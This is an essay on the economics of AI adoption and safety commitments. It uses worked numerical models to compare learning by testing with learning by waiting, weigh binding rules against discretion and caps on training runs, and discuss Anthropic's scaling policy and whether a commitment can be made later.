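*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) traces this problem to environmental economics papers from 1984. Those papers showed that if people can learn about a resource only by using some of it up, they should use at least a little. For example, a country has to drill to find out whether it has oil. Attanasi and Montesano distinguish the value of waiting for evidence from the value of testing. In their model, waiting leads to all-or-nothing decisions, while testing often leads to partial development, because a deeper well or a larger clearing reveals more but also destroys more.

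Two papers on AI give different advice largely because they make different assumptions on this point. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), people learn about the risk only as time passes. The economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, after which each sector using it does harm and some sectors can't switch back. Each period without a disaster lowers the chance of one in future. If the initial chance is 15%, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of 20% a year, the chance falls to about 6% after five years without a disaster and about 2% after ten.

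A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output it would bring today exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors should go first. Under weak assumptions, adoption should start slowly and speed up only when society is fairly sure no disaster is coming. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too quickly. If a regulator cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

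Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that harm grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. In their formula, the net damage the planner should tolerate in a sector is proportional to the gap between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 5%, raising growth from 3% to 4% halves this tolerance, if beliefs and the current quality of the technology stay the same. The result would weaken if better models also brought better defences, so that harm grew more slowly than capability.

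In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans replies that laboratories can find a technology's direct effects but not those that appear once people change their behaviour in response to it.

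### One case worked three ways

Gans's model has two periods. In each, a planner chooses the level of adoption, x, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Adoption brings a benefit b per unit and, if the technology is harmful, damage d per unit, where d is larger than b. The planner's initial estimate of the probability of harm is µ, and a payoff in the second period counts δ times as much as the same payoff in the first.

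If the technology is harmful, the planner discovers this before the second period with probability x. Adoption in a fifth of the economy, for example, has a one-in-five chance of revealing the harm. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

Take b = 1, d = 5, µ = 0.15 and δ = 0.9. Each unit of adoption then brings an expected 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.25, so the planner starts out mildly optimistic and, if nothing goes wrong, will adopt fully in the second period. The expected value of choosing x in the first period is

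x(b − µd) + δ(b − µd) + δµ(d − b) × S,

where S is the share of the second period's net harm that the planner expects to avoid by learning. With these figures, the formula becomes 0.25x + 0.225 + 0.54S. The three cases differ only in S.

**Reversible adoption, learning by doing.** The planner discovers harm with probability x and can then withdraw the technology everywhere, so S = x. The value, 0.225 + 0.79x, is highest at full adoption because more use brings both more immediate benefit and more information.

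**Irreversible adoption, learning by doing.** The planner still discovers harm with probability x, but can then spare only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted, so S = x(1 − x). With no adoption the planner learns nothing, and with full adoption it learns everything but can do nothing about it. Learning alone would favour adoption in half of the economy, but the immediate benefit pushes the best level higher. Setting the slope of the value to zero gives

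x = [b − µd + δµ(d − b)] / [2δµ(d − b)],

which is 0.79/1.08, or about 0.73.

**Irreversible adoption, learning by waiting.** Suppose time alone would reveal harm with probability 0.8, whatever the level of adoption. Then S = 0.8(1 − x), and the value is 0.657 − 0.182x. Early adoption lowers the value, so the planner should adopt nothing yet.

| Adoption | Source of evidence | Best first-period adoption | Expected value | Value of full adoption now |
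|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Use | 1 | 1.015 | 1.015 |
| Irreversible | Use | 0.73 | 0.514 | 0.475 |
| Irreversible | Time, with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0.657 | 0.475 |

The planner has the same beliefs and payoffs in all three cases, yet the best decision ranges from adopting everywhere to adopting nowhere. In the third case, the best decision also depends on the strength of the evidence. If time would reveal harm with a probability below about 0.46, the planner should adopt fully at once, because the expected loss from delay would be greater than the harm it avoided.

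Learning by doing can also justify adoption by a planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good. With b = 1 and d = 5, a planner who will learn nothing should adopt only if µ is below 0.2. If adoption is reversible, a planner who learns by doing should adopt fully whenever µ is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9/5.9,

or about 0.32. The January 2024 draft of the paper prints a minus sign in this denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.46, but the expected payoff in its proof leads to the formula above.

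If adoption is irreversible, the pessimistic planner should be more careful. At µ = 0.22 it should adopt in about 44% of the economy, for an expected gain of only 0.06, and above about 0.23 it should not adopt at all. The optimistic planner should be careful too, adopting fully only if µ is below about 0.12. Gans concludes from such results that a pause is not necessarily the cautious choice, because it can delay the discovery of harm.

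Better defences, such as the investments in cybersecurity and trusted sources of information that Gans mentions, would lower d. If the planner learns by waiting and adoption is irreversible, reducing d from 5 to below about 4.3 changes the best choice from no adoption to full adoption. If the planner learns by doing and adoption is reversible, a lower d makes the technology more attractive but weakens the argument for using it as an experiment, because there is less harm to discover.

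### How much a small trial can teach

Gans's figure of 0.73 depends on the assumption that the chance of discovering harm rises in step with use. If a trial in 5% of the economy would instead reveal harm with probability 0.8, the trial would be worth about 0.648 in the irreversible case, compared with 0.514 for the best choice under Gans's assumption. That is almost as much as the value of waiting for evidence that arrives with time. So even if people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, they may not need to use it much.

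*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), written for a general audience, similarly proposed small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while it is still possible to limit them.

A developer can often run such a trial by offering a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. Suppose a year of hosted use brings half the benefits and half the harms of publication and, if the model is dangerous, reveals the danger with probability q. The developer then publishes the weights if it has found no danger, and otherwise shuts the service down. This plan is worth 2 in the first year and 4 + 5q in the second, so it is better than publishing now if q is above 0.4. A laboratory test during a year without release would have to detect dangerous models with a probability above 0.8 to be better than publishing now.

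A trial has to produce knowledge that the developer will use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of companies that buy AI, compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can lead a company to run pilots but delay full deployment, because a system installed today may capture only part of the later improvements. The model considers a company's own profits but not harm to others. It still supports the general point that running a trial and deploying fully are different decisions.

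Cutting back on an activity can also be a way to learn about its effects. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) argue in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* that people who doubt that humans cause global warming should still want to reduce emissions, because the climate's response would help show who is right. Raising emissions would also provide evidence, but would be harder to undo. Similarly, a developer that suspects a feature encourages dependence could withdraw it from some users and see whether they are better off.

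### Which AI risks allow which kind of learning

Laboratory tests suit dangers that depend mainly on what a model can do. Before anyone outside the company has access to a model, testers can measure whether it gives usable help with a weapon or can break into a test network. Gans writes that laboratory learning works when the processes researchers study stay the same in real use, as they roughly do for drugs and building materials. The case for waiting is strongest for dangers that depend mainly on a model's abilities, provided the tests are good and fast enough.

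Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule for risks that developers can study in this way. A regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial in a "sandbox", a restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, it uses the results to decide between public release and withdrawal. In their model, this procedure achieves the best outcome for society. A tax on expected harm does not, because developers differ in how dangerous they think their systems are and the regulator cannot observe what they believe.

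Effects on society are harder to study in a laboratory. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which may weaken students' motivation by making assessment harder, but may eventually provide new forms of personal teaching. A short trial could find the first effect and miss the second. It could also miss the harm from a social media algorithm that seems harmless until millions of people use it. Staged deployment is the more natural way to learn about such effects, but developers and regulators would have to be able to reverse each stage. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could give up language models even after evidence of harm to learning, which would make adopting them irreversible.

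People can learn from incidents about dangers that nobody thought to test for, but this is an acceptable way to learn only if society can bear the first incidents. In the reversible version of Gans's model, with µ = 0.15, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the damage is less than about 12 times the benefit. Beyond that point, the expected harm in the first period outweighs what the planner would gain from learning. The damage from a failed customer-service system would be well within this limit, but an engineered pandemic would far exceed it.

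Gans also assumes that damage is proportional to use, so that a trial in 5% of the economy risks only 5% of the harm. That is reasonable for bad medical advice but wrong for a model that could help one person release a pathogen, since that person might be among the first few thousand users. A small trial of such a model would expose the public to much of the danger with little chance of a warning. The argument for learning by doing therefore fails for the dangers that laboratory tests suit best, so developers have good reason to rely on laboratory tests for those dangers and to learn about the rest through use.

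Developers can get some evidence only by building more capable systems, even if nobody outside the company uses them. A control method may work on today's models but fail on stronger ones, and researchers can find out for certain only by training a stronger one. A pause in scaling up would delay that evidence, but it would not delay research on existing models. The developer could also train a somewhat stronger model instead of a much stronger one. The argument about small trials applies here too, with capability in place of the number of users.

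How much people learn from use also depends on how closely they look for harm. In Gans's model, wider adoption is the only way to raise the chance of discovering harm, but in practice a developer can also raise it by monitoring use more closely or making incidents easier to report. Gans adds that countries can learn from adoption elsewhere, which tempts each to let others adopt first and leads to too little learning overall. Gans also reports that Guerreiro and colleagues found, in an earlier version of their paper, that developers have less reason than society to investigate harms.

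### Evidence that comes late or misleads

A study that takes as long as Anthropic's trial on biological risk can produce correct results about a model that hardly anyone still uses. Those results are less useful the more the newer models differ from the one studied.

Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a new one has a 20% chance, and that if the old model is dangerous, the new one is too. Next year the developer will decide whether to release the new model's weights, which would bring a gain of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 50 if it is dangerous. Without further evidence, the developer should withhold them. With a perfect test of the new model, it could release the weights only if the model is safe, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

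A perfect study of the old model is worth less. If it finds danger, the developer withholds the new model as well. If it finds none, the chance that the new model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 11%, which is low enough to justify release, though the risk is still substantial. The study is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.

If the new model is a bigger advance and has a 30% chance of being dangerous, a clean result for the old model lowers that chance only to about 22%. The developer should still withhold the weights, so the study is worth nothing for this decision, although a perfect test of the new model would be worth 7. Rapid progress can therefore reduce the value of evidence even while researchers produce more of it. Evidence that an old model is dangerous stays useful for longer than evidence that it is safe, because a more capable model is likely to share the old model's dangers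 and may be dangerous even if the old model was safe.

Learning can also mislead people for a time, even when they reason correctly. In the irreversible version of Gans's example, a harmful technology goes undetected in the first period about 27% of the time. The planner then lowers its estimate of the probability of harm from 15% to about 4.5% and adopts the technology everywhere. A harmful technology is adopted this way in about 4% of all cases. Seeing no harm in the first period is usually a good sign, but in these cases learning makes the outcome worse.

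The danger is greater if people overestimate how quickly harm would become apparent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model it hosts is dangerous, and that a year of hosted use would have an 80% chance of revealing the danger if the model is dangerous. After a year with no sign of danger, it would lower its estimate to about 8% and, given the payoffs in the weight-release example, publish the weights. If the true chance of detection is only 20%, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 26%, well above the 17% at which publication stops being worthwhile. Each further quiet year would raise the developer's confidence too much. Weak but growing optimism of this kind is one reason the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo favour speed limits on development.

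A developer can check its assumption about detection without waiting for a real incident. It can have testers misuse the hosted model in ways it already knows are harmful, and count how many attempts its monitors catch. If the monitors catch one in five, a year without alarms is weak evidence that the model is safe.

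## What a binding commitment buys, and when it is worth its rigidity

New evidence about AI is useful only if next year's decision-maker acts on it as today's planner would want. Kydland and Prescott showed that even a well-informed and far-sighted decision-maker may not do so. In one of their examples, a government wants inventors to expect patent protection, because otherwise few would do the work. But once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it. A government that always did what was best at the time would never honour a patent, and people who foresaw this would put less effort into inventing.

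An AI regulator could have the same problem. Suppose it promises not to fine developers that report near misses. When a report reveals serious negligence, a fine will look justified, and the regulator will already have the information it wanted. Developers that expect it to break its promise will not report their near misses.

Kydland and Prescott show that a government will want to keep to its plan only if people's expectations of the later policy didn't affect their earlier choices, or if those choices didn't matter.

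*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) uses a simple model of inflation to show how much worse off society can be without a binding commitment. Society's loss is half the sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by a point. Suppose unemployment is normally 5%. If a rule holds inflation at zero, the loss is 12.5. A central bank with discretion could halve that loss by surprising people with 2.5% inflation, but people will anticipate this. Expected and actual inflation then rise to 5%, where the harm from slightly more inflation would cancel the benefit of lower unemployment. Unemployment is still 5%, and the loss is 25.

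### Who will hold the option

In the weight-release example, the developer has so far counted everyone's gains and losses. The loss of 50 from a dangerous model is the usual benefit of 10 minus a harm of 60. Suppose next year's managers will collect the benefit but bear only a tenth of the harm. They would gain 10 − 6 = 4 by publishing a model they know to be dangerous, so they would publish it. They would do the same whenever they bore less than a sixth of the harm.

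For society, waiting for the test is then worth 4 instead of 9, because the managers will publish regardless of the result. The quasi-option value of 5 is lost, even though the test is perfect. Publishing immediately would be worth 8, so waiting a year makes society worse off unless something also constrains the decision afterwards. A binding rule that allowed publication only if the model passed would restore the value of waiting to 9.

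The developer may not know whether next year's managers will ignore bad news. If the probability that they will is z, waiting is worth 9 − 5z. Publishing now is worth 8, so waiting is better only if z is below one in five. A developer that doubts its own future judgement therefore has less reason to wait, unless it can also bind itself.

A weaker bias matters mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. Managers who bear half the harm will publish if the chance of danger is below one in three, but publishing benefits society only if the chance is below one in six. If the test clearly shows that the model is safe or dangerous, they will make the right choice. If it leaves a 25% chance of danger, they will publish, at an expected loss to society of 5. Better tests can therefore reduce the damage that bias does.

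### A fixed rule against full discretion

Many decisions are a matter of degree. Suppose a developer is deciding now how large a training run to allow next year, on a scale from 0 (no run) to 1 (the largest run that any plausible evidence could justify). The best size depends on what the developer learns about its safeguards in the meantime. The loss equals the square of the difference between the chosen size and the best size.

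If the developer fixes the size now, it should choose the average of the possible best sizes. Its expected loss is then their variance, σ². If it leaves the decision to next year's managers, they will know the best size but will want a run larger by b, so the loss will be b². Discretion is better if b is less than σ. If every best size from 0 to 1 is equally likely, σ² is 1/12, so discretion is better if b is below about 0.29.

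The managers may not learn everything they need to know. If the evidence will explain only a share r of the variance, discretion loses b² + (1 − r)σ² and is better than the fixed rule only if

b² < rσ².

Faster learning raises r, and stronger commercial pressure raises b. Suppose the evidence will explain 30% of the variance and the managers will overshoot by 0.1. The explained variance is 0.025 and the loss from bias is 0.01, so the developer should leave the decision to the managers. If the evidence instead explains 60% of the variance but the bias rises to 0.25, the explained variance is 0.05 and the loss is 0.0625, so the developer should fix the size now. Because the loss is the square of the bias, doubling the bias means the evidence must explain four times as much of the variance to justify discretion.

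Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion about a superior who could also ask a better-informed subordinate for advice. The superior should hand over the decision if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

### Why a cap usually does better than either

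The developer can also let the managers choose any size up to a cap. Suppose b is 0.2 and the cap is 0.8. If the best size is below 0.6, the managers get the run they want, which is 0.2 too large. If it is above 0.6, the cap limits them to a run of 0.8, which is at most 0.2 too large or too small. The average error is therefore smaller than under full discretion.

The best cap equals the average of the best sizes in the cases where it binds. Here it binds when the best size is between 0.6 and 1, and the average of those sizes is 0.8. In general the best cap is 1 − b, and the expected loss is

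b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Loss with a fixed size | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

A cap adds little if the bias is small, because full discretion already works well. It helps most at around b = 0.3, where the fixed rule and full discretion are about equally bad. From b = 0.5 upward, the managers would always choose the largest run allowed, so giving them a choice has no benefit. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other rule does better in this case, including rules that use chance. They credit Melumad and Shibano with showing earlier that the same rule is the best of those that don't use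 chance.

The example assumes that a run that is too large is as bad as one that is too small by the same amount, which is a poor assumption if the danger is a catastrophe. If overshooting is k times as bad as undershooting, the best cap falls to 1 − b√k. When overshooting is four times as bad, the best cap at b = 0.2 is 0.6 instead of 0.8, and discretion stops being worthwhile once b reaches 1/3.

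When the plausible answers are few and far apart, a short list of permitted options can be better than a cap. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with a bias of 0.1. Applied to training runs, the best size is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the managers would like 0.5 or 1 respectively. If the developer allows only 0.4 and 0.9, the managers will choose correctly each time, because the best size is also the permitted size closer to what they want. The best cap, 0.9, would let them choose 0.5 when 0.4 is best. Safety frameworks that divide models into a few levels, with set safeguards for each, work roughly like such a list.

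The developer also needs some idea of how likely the different answers are. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule-maker that has no such idea and wants to minimize its worst possible loss. If b is 0.5 or less, no fixed set of permitted sizes improves on full discretion, because any rule that lets the managers respond to the evidence sometimes lets them overshoot by the full b. The rule-maker can do better by combining a default with a higher range whose limits it draws at random, but at b = 0.2 this reduces the worst loss only from 0.040 to 0.039. Jia finds that if the rule-maker knows only the average, and that average exceeds the bias, the best rule is a cap drawn at random.

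### How much the news has to matter

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) ask how far people should restrict their own future spending if they expect both to learn about their needs and to feel tempted. People place a value θ on immediate spending, which they learn only after setting the restrictions. When tempted, they give the future only a fraction β of the weight they gave it beforehand. The paper shows that the same mathematics applies when people only partly consider how their choices benefit others, so it is a reasonable model of a developer that bears only part of the harm.

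Suppose a developer will divide next year's computing budget between making its models more capable and making them safer. The value of the capability work, θ, will be either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability. The managers will give safety only a fraction β = 0.6 of the weight it deserves. When θ is 0.8, they will behave as unbiased managers would if θ were 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so they will want more capability work than even a θ of 1.2 could justify. If they were given extra freedom for the high case, they would want to use it in the low case too, so the developer should fix the budget in advance.

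With two possible values, Amador and colleagues prove that the person should have no discretion if

β ≤ θ_low / θ_high.

The ratio here is 0.67, above 0.6. If θ will instead be either 0.5 or 1.5, the ratio falls to 0.33, and discretion becomes worthwhile even though the managers are as biased as before. When θ is 0.5, they behave as if it were 0.83, which is well below 1.5, so the developer can design a separate option for each case.

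If each 1% increase in either kind of work adds a constant amount of benefit, the best share for capability work is 33% in the low case and 60% in the high case. Left to themselves, the managers would choose 45% and 71%. If the developer offers only 33% and 60%, the managers will pick the right one each time, and the developer will lose nothing to temptation. In the earlier case, the best shares were 44% and 55%, too close together for this to work, so the best available rule was a fixed 50%.

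When θ can take any value in a range, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, because the largest requests exceed what any news could justify. If β is 0.6 and θ can't exceed 1.5, managers who see any θ above 0.9 will ask for more capability work than even the best possible news would warrant, so giving them freedom in those cases gains nothing. The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger.

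This argument holds only if there is an upper limit on how strong the case for going ahead could be. Amador and colleagues give an example with no such limit, in which very high values of θ are rare but not rare enough to ignore, and the best rule is full flexibility. People who think a rival may be about to gain a decisive lead sometimes reason as if AI were like this, because that threat would justify almost any training run. The chance of an extreme catastrophe does not support flexibility in the same way, because it is a reason to train less, which a cap on training always allows.

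The published version of the inflation study, by Athey and colleagues (2005), found that society should legislate an inflation cap. The central bank knows things about the economy that the public doesn't, and society wants it to use that knowledge. But the bank will also be tempted to claim repeatedly that the economy needs a stimulus. The cap should be lower when this temptation is stronger relative to the importance of what the bank knows, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

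In their simple model, discretion is better than a rule of zero inflation only if the information that the bank alone can see varies a lot. Suppose that this information is the least harmful inflation rate, which varies around zero with standard deviation σ. With unemployment normally at 5%, the extra inflation under discretion makes the loss 12.5 higher than under the best possible policy. A rule of zero inflation makes the loss σ²/4 higher, because the bank cannot respond to what it sees. Discretion is therefore better only if σ is above about 7 percentage points.

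### When outsiders can check the evidence

In all of these models, the later decision-maker knows something that nobody can write into the rule. Without that assumption, there would be no tradeoff between commitment and flexibility. Amador and colleagues note that if an outside party could observe and verify that information, a person could sign a contract based on it and avoid temptation altogether.

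The rule that let the developer publish only a model that passed the test was of this kind. It was worth 9, the same as leaving the decision to an unbiased developer. An if-then commitment is meant to achieve the same result. If outsiders could reliably tell whether a model had the capability in question, a developer would have little reason to ask for discretion over the response.

At present, companies often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but it could not say whether they had crossed them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but found that its own uncertainty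 was a weak argument for asking others to act.

Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence, or may disagree about what it means. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), developers' safety policies share no common threshold for a dangerous capability, and their voluntary commitments don't require them to justify their safety decisions in any forum. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the company's new risk reports rely largely on its own account. A rule based on evidence the developer controls can also distort that evidence, as the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments under its old policy showed.

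Yared (2019) points out in *Rising Government Debt* that news can be public and still be impossible to write into a rule. Everyone can see a financial crisis, but it is hard to define its depth beforehand in words a court could apply. The same is true of many judgements about AI, such as whether a model's behaviour in testing shows that it would try to deceive its operators. Other facts are much easier to specify, such as how much computing power a training run used and whether the developer ran a named test before release. Developers can make firm commitments about these and lose little flexibility.

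A rule based on an imperfect test may still be better than leaving the decision to the developer. Suppose that next year the developer will know for certain whether its model is dangerous, but outsiders will see only the result of a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Allowing publication only after a pass is worth 4 + 5 × 0.9 − 9 × 0.02, or about 8.3. Leaving the decision to an unbiased developer would be worth 9, and leaving it to one that ignored bad news would be worth 4. The rule is therefore better if the chance that the developer would ignore bad news is more than about 14%. If the test caught only half of dangerous models, this threshold would rise to 54%.

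Independent testing can thus reduce the drawbacks of commitment as well as expose bad behaviour. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists testing and auditing among the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026, along with evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could verify some of what only the developer can see today, but they could not settle questions that the developer's own scientists find ambiguous.

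### Where savings and inflation are poor guides to AI

A developer that limits its own training may find that a rival does the training instead, a risk with no equivalent for people who lock away their savings. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for declining to commit unilaterally. That reason could be an excuse for following commercial interests or a sound response to new facts that the original promise did not allow for. In the models, the behaviour of rivals raises both b and σ², and an outsider may be unable to tell which of them explains a particular decision. A law that binds every developer avoids much of this difficulty, at least within one country.

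The rule-maker in these models doesn't know what the news will be, but does know the range of possibilities. AI developers know much less. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and two and a half years later they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves.

Getting the range wrong can add more loss than a cap would otherwise prevent. Suppose the developer sets a cap of 0.8 for managers with a bias of 0.2, but better safeguards arrive and the best run size turns out to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The expected loss is then about 0.121, compared with 0.040 under full discretion. Had the developer been right about the range, the cap would have reduced the expected loss by only 0.011. The cap is therefore worth having only if the chance of this kind of mistake is below about 12%. The case for the cap is stronger if an oversized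 run does more harm than an undersized one.

Athey and colleagues also assume that what the central bank learns in one period doesn't help predict what it will learn in the next. But if a developer's method of controlling its models works badly this year, it will probably work badly next year. Yared reports that when private information persists, the best rule for a government's budget depends on how well its past decisions matched its targets. A similar rule for AI might tighten the limits on a developer that had repeatedly reported low risk and turned out to be wrong.

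The size of the bias is also uncertain, but this may matter less, since He and colleagues show that their rule remains the best one even if the rule-maker knows only an upper limit on the bias. More seriously, the calculations assume that the decision-maker obeys the rule. Yared cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that governments comply with their own budget rules only about half the time. If the managers ignored the cap of 0.8 half the time, regardless of the evidence, the expected loss would rise from 0.029 to about 0.035. That would still be better than full discretion, but half the gain would be lost.

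These differences weaken the case for detailed rules about distant and unfamiliar systems more than the case for limits on the next model, whose abilities developers can partly foresee. They also make it unwise to take the numerical caps literally. The comparison between usable evidence and bias still applies, because it does not depend on the particular curve or scale.

### What else a commitment can bring

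A commitment can be useful even if it never changes a later decision about release. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the original aims of safety frameworks was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company has said publicly that training a certain kind of model without certain protections is unsafe, its staff have a reason to get those protections ready in time. The prospect of embarrassment if they fall short may be enough to motivate them, even if the company could break its promise.

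Anthropic considers this part of its policy a success, and says that having to comply led it to develop better filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. A company might get some of the same benefit from a standard it can still change. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei attributes the recent training delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had only just set for itself.

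A commitment can also influence rivals and the law. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it hoped that other developers would adopt the approach and start a "race to the top", in which they would earn permission to build more powerful models by solving safety problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund write that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a voluntary promise helps to bring about a law that binds everybody, it may be worth making even for a developer that could not keep it alone for long. But weakening a commitment can also influence rivals, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

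The benefit of commitment closest to Kydland and Prescott's theory is that people act on promises they trust. Inventors invest because they expect patents to last. In AI, an engineer might join a company because of what it has promised to do. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that the old policy, unlike any vaguer promises, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

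This gain depends on credibility much more than the others do, and a company can lose credibility even by changing a policy for good reasons. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy, but they report that some people have lost trust in its commitments. They note that the old policy had always allowed exceptions, and that the company had not corrected the impression that it was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. If that view spreads, a developer that intends to keep its promises will find it harder to persuade anybody to rely on them.

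## Whether a commitment can be made later

A developer or government that doesn't commit this year usually keeps the option to commit next year, but one that has already committed may find it hard to get out. A commitment therefore resembles the irreversible investments in the theory of waiting.

Haubrich and Ritter (1995) worked out this idea for central banks in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, which developed a 1992 paper called *Commitment as irreversible investment*. Earlier models had assumed that a government chooses between rules and discretion once and for all. Haubrich and Ritter noted that, taken literally, this would mean Americans had settled the matter by 1914, when they founded the Federal Reserve.

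### Commitment as an investment

Each year a shock, u, hits the economy. The central bank sees it before the public does, and then decides whether to adopt a rule of zero inflation, which in the basic model lasts forever. Under the rule the bank cannot respond to shocks. Under discretion it can, but people expect it to inflate. If K is the gap between normal output and the best level of output, and a is the weight the bank puts on inflation, this year's loss is higher under discretion than under the rule by

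K²/a − u²/(1 + a).

The first term is the loss from the inflation people expect, and the second is the gain from responding to the shock. Discretion is better than the rule only in years with a large shock in either direction.

Haubrich and Ritter give an example with K = 1, a = 2 and shocks with a variance of 1. The rule is better by about 0.17 a year on average, so a bank that had to choose once and for all, before seeing any shocks, would choose the rule. If it looked only at the current year, it would prefer discretion when the shock was larger than about 1.22, which happens in 22% of years. But a bank that can wait commits only if the shock is smaller than 1.02, so it prefers discretion in 30% of years. When the shock is between 1.02 and 1.22, the bank accepts a higher loss this year to keep its discretion in case next year's shock is large. If next year's shock is small, it can adopt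 the rule then.

Greater uncertainty makes the bank more reluctant to commit, which is Bernanke's bad news principle applied to policy. When Haubrich and Ritter raised the variance of the shocks by 10%, the share of years in which the bank would commit fell from about 70% to 65%.

But the delay is usually short. The chance that the bank goes five years without committing is only about 0.25%, because a large shock in one year does not make another more likely the next. Haubrich and Ritter conclude that option value can explain why governments put off adopting a rule during a war or recession, but does not generally justify giving up on rules. For an AI developer, the argument for waiting is strongest when present conditions are unusual and likely to pass. If its models will be just as poorly understood next year, the same argument could delay a commitment for a long time.

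Governments can also abandon rules. In a fuller version of the model, adopting the rule has one cost and breaking it has another. With both costs set at 1, the equations imply that a bank without the rule adopts it if the shock is below about 0.93, while a bank with the rule keeps it unless the shock exceeds about 2.6. Between those limits, the bank neither adopts the rule nor breaks it. A developer may likewise be right to keep a safety rule that it would not adopt today.

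Economists had already studied rules with escape clauses, notably Robert Flood and Peter Isard in 1989 and Susanne Lohmann in 1992. In those models, the bank chooses a rule by its average results and can set it aside in an emergency, after which the rule applies again. In Haubrich and Ritter's model, the bank must decide again whether to commit. It may choose to wait, and if it commits, it incurs the cost again. Haubrich and Ritter interpret the American return to gold after the Civil War this way, treating the Resumption Act of 1875, which promised convertibility by 1879, as a new commitment after a period of discretion.

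### How the option to commit can expire

Haubrich and Ritter assume that a government that does not commit today can still commit tomorrow. Their government also has constant aims and understands its own temptation, so it will always see the value of a rule. In the weight-release example, however, the managers who ignore bad news would gain 4 by publishing a model they knew to be dangerous, so they would refuse to sign a rule against it. A stronger bias makes a rule more valuable, but it also makes the later decision-maker less willing to adopt one.

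Political attention can also pass. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the obstacles to acting on that agreement, including competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. A legislature that waits a year for better evidence cannot count on the companies still asking for restraint.

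Agreement may become harder once the parties know whom a rule will hurt. Suppose three developers consider a rule that would slow down whichever of them is ahead next year. The leader would lose 6 and each of the others would gain 4. Today each developer has a one-in-three chance of leading, so each expects to gain about 0.7 and all three would sign. If they wait until next year, the leader will refuse to sign, though a law could still bind it.

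In this case, learning itself removes the option to commit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of two states that can race to build superintelligence or pause together. States are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Under moderate uncertainty, a pause is rational in more cases, because neither state is sure that anyone can win.

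Uncertainty about who will gain can also prevent agreement. Haubrich and Ritter cite Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, who showed that voters may reject a reform that most of them would support once they knew how it affected them. In that case, waiting would make a rule easier to adopt. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the potential losers will have a veto.

### What a small chance of expiry does to the value of waiting

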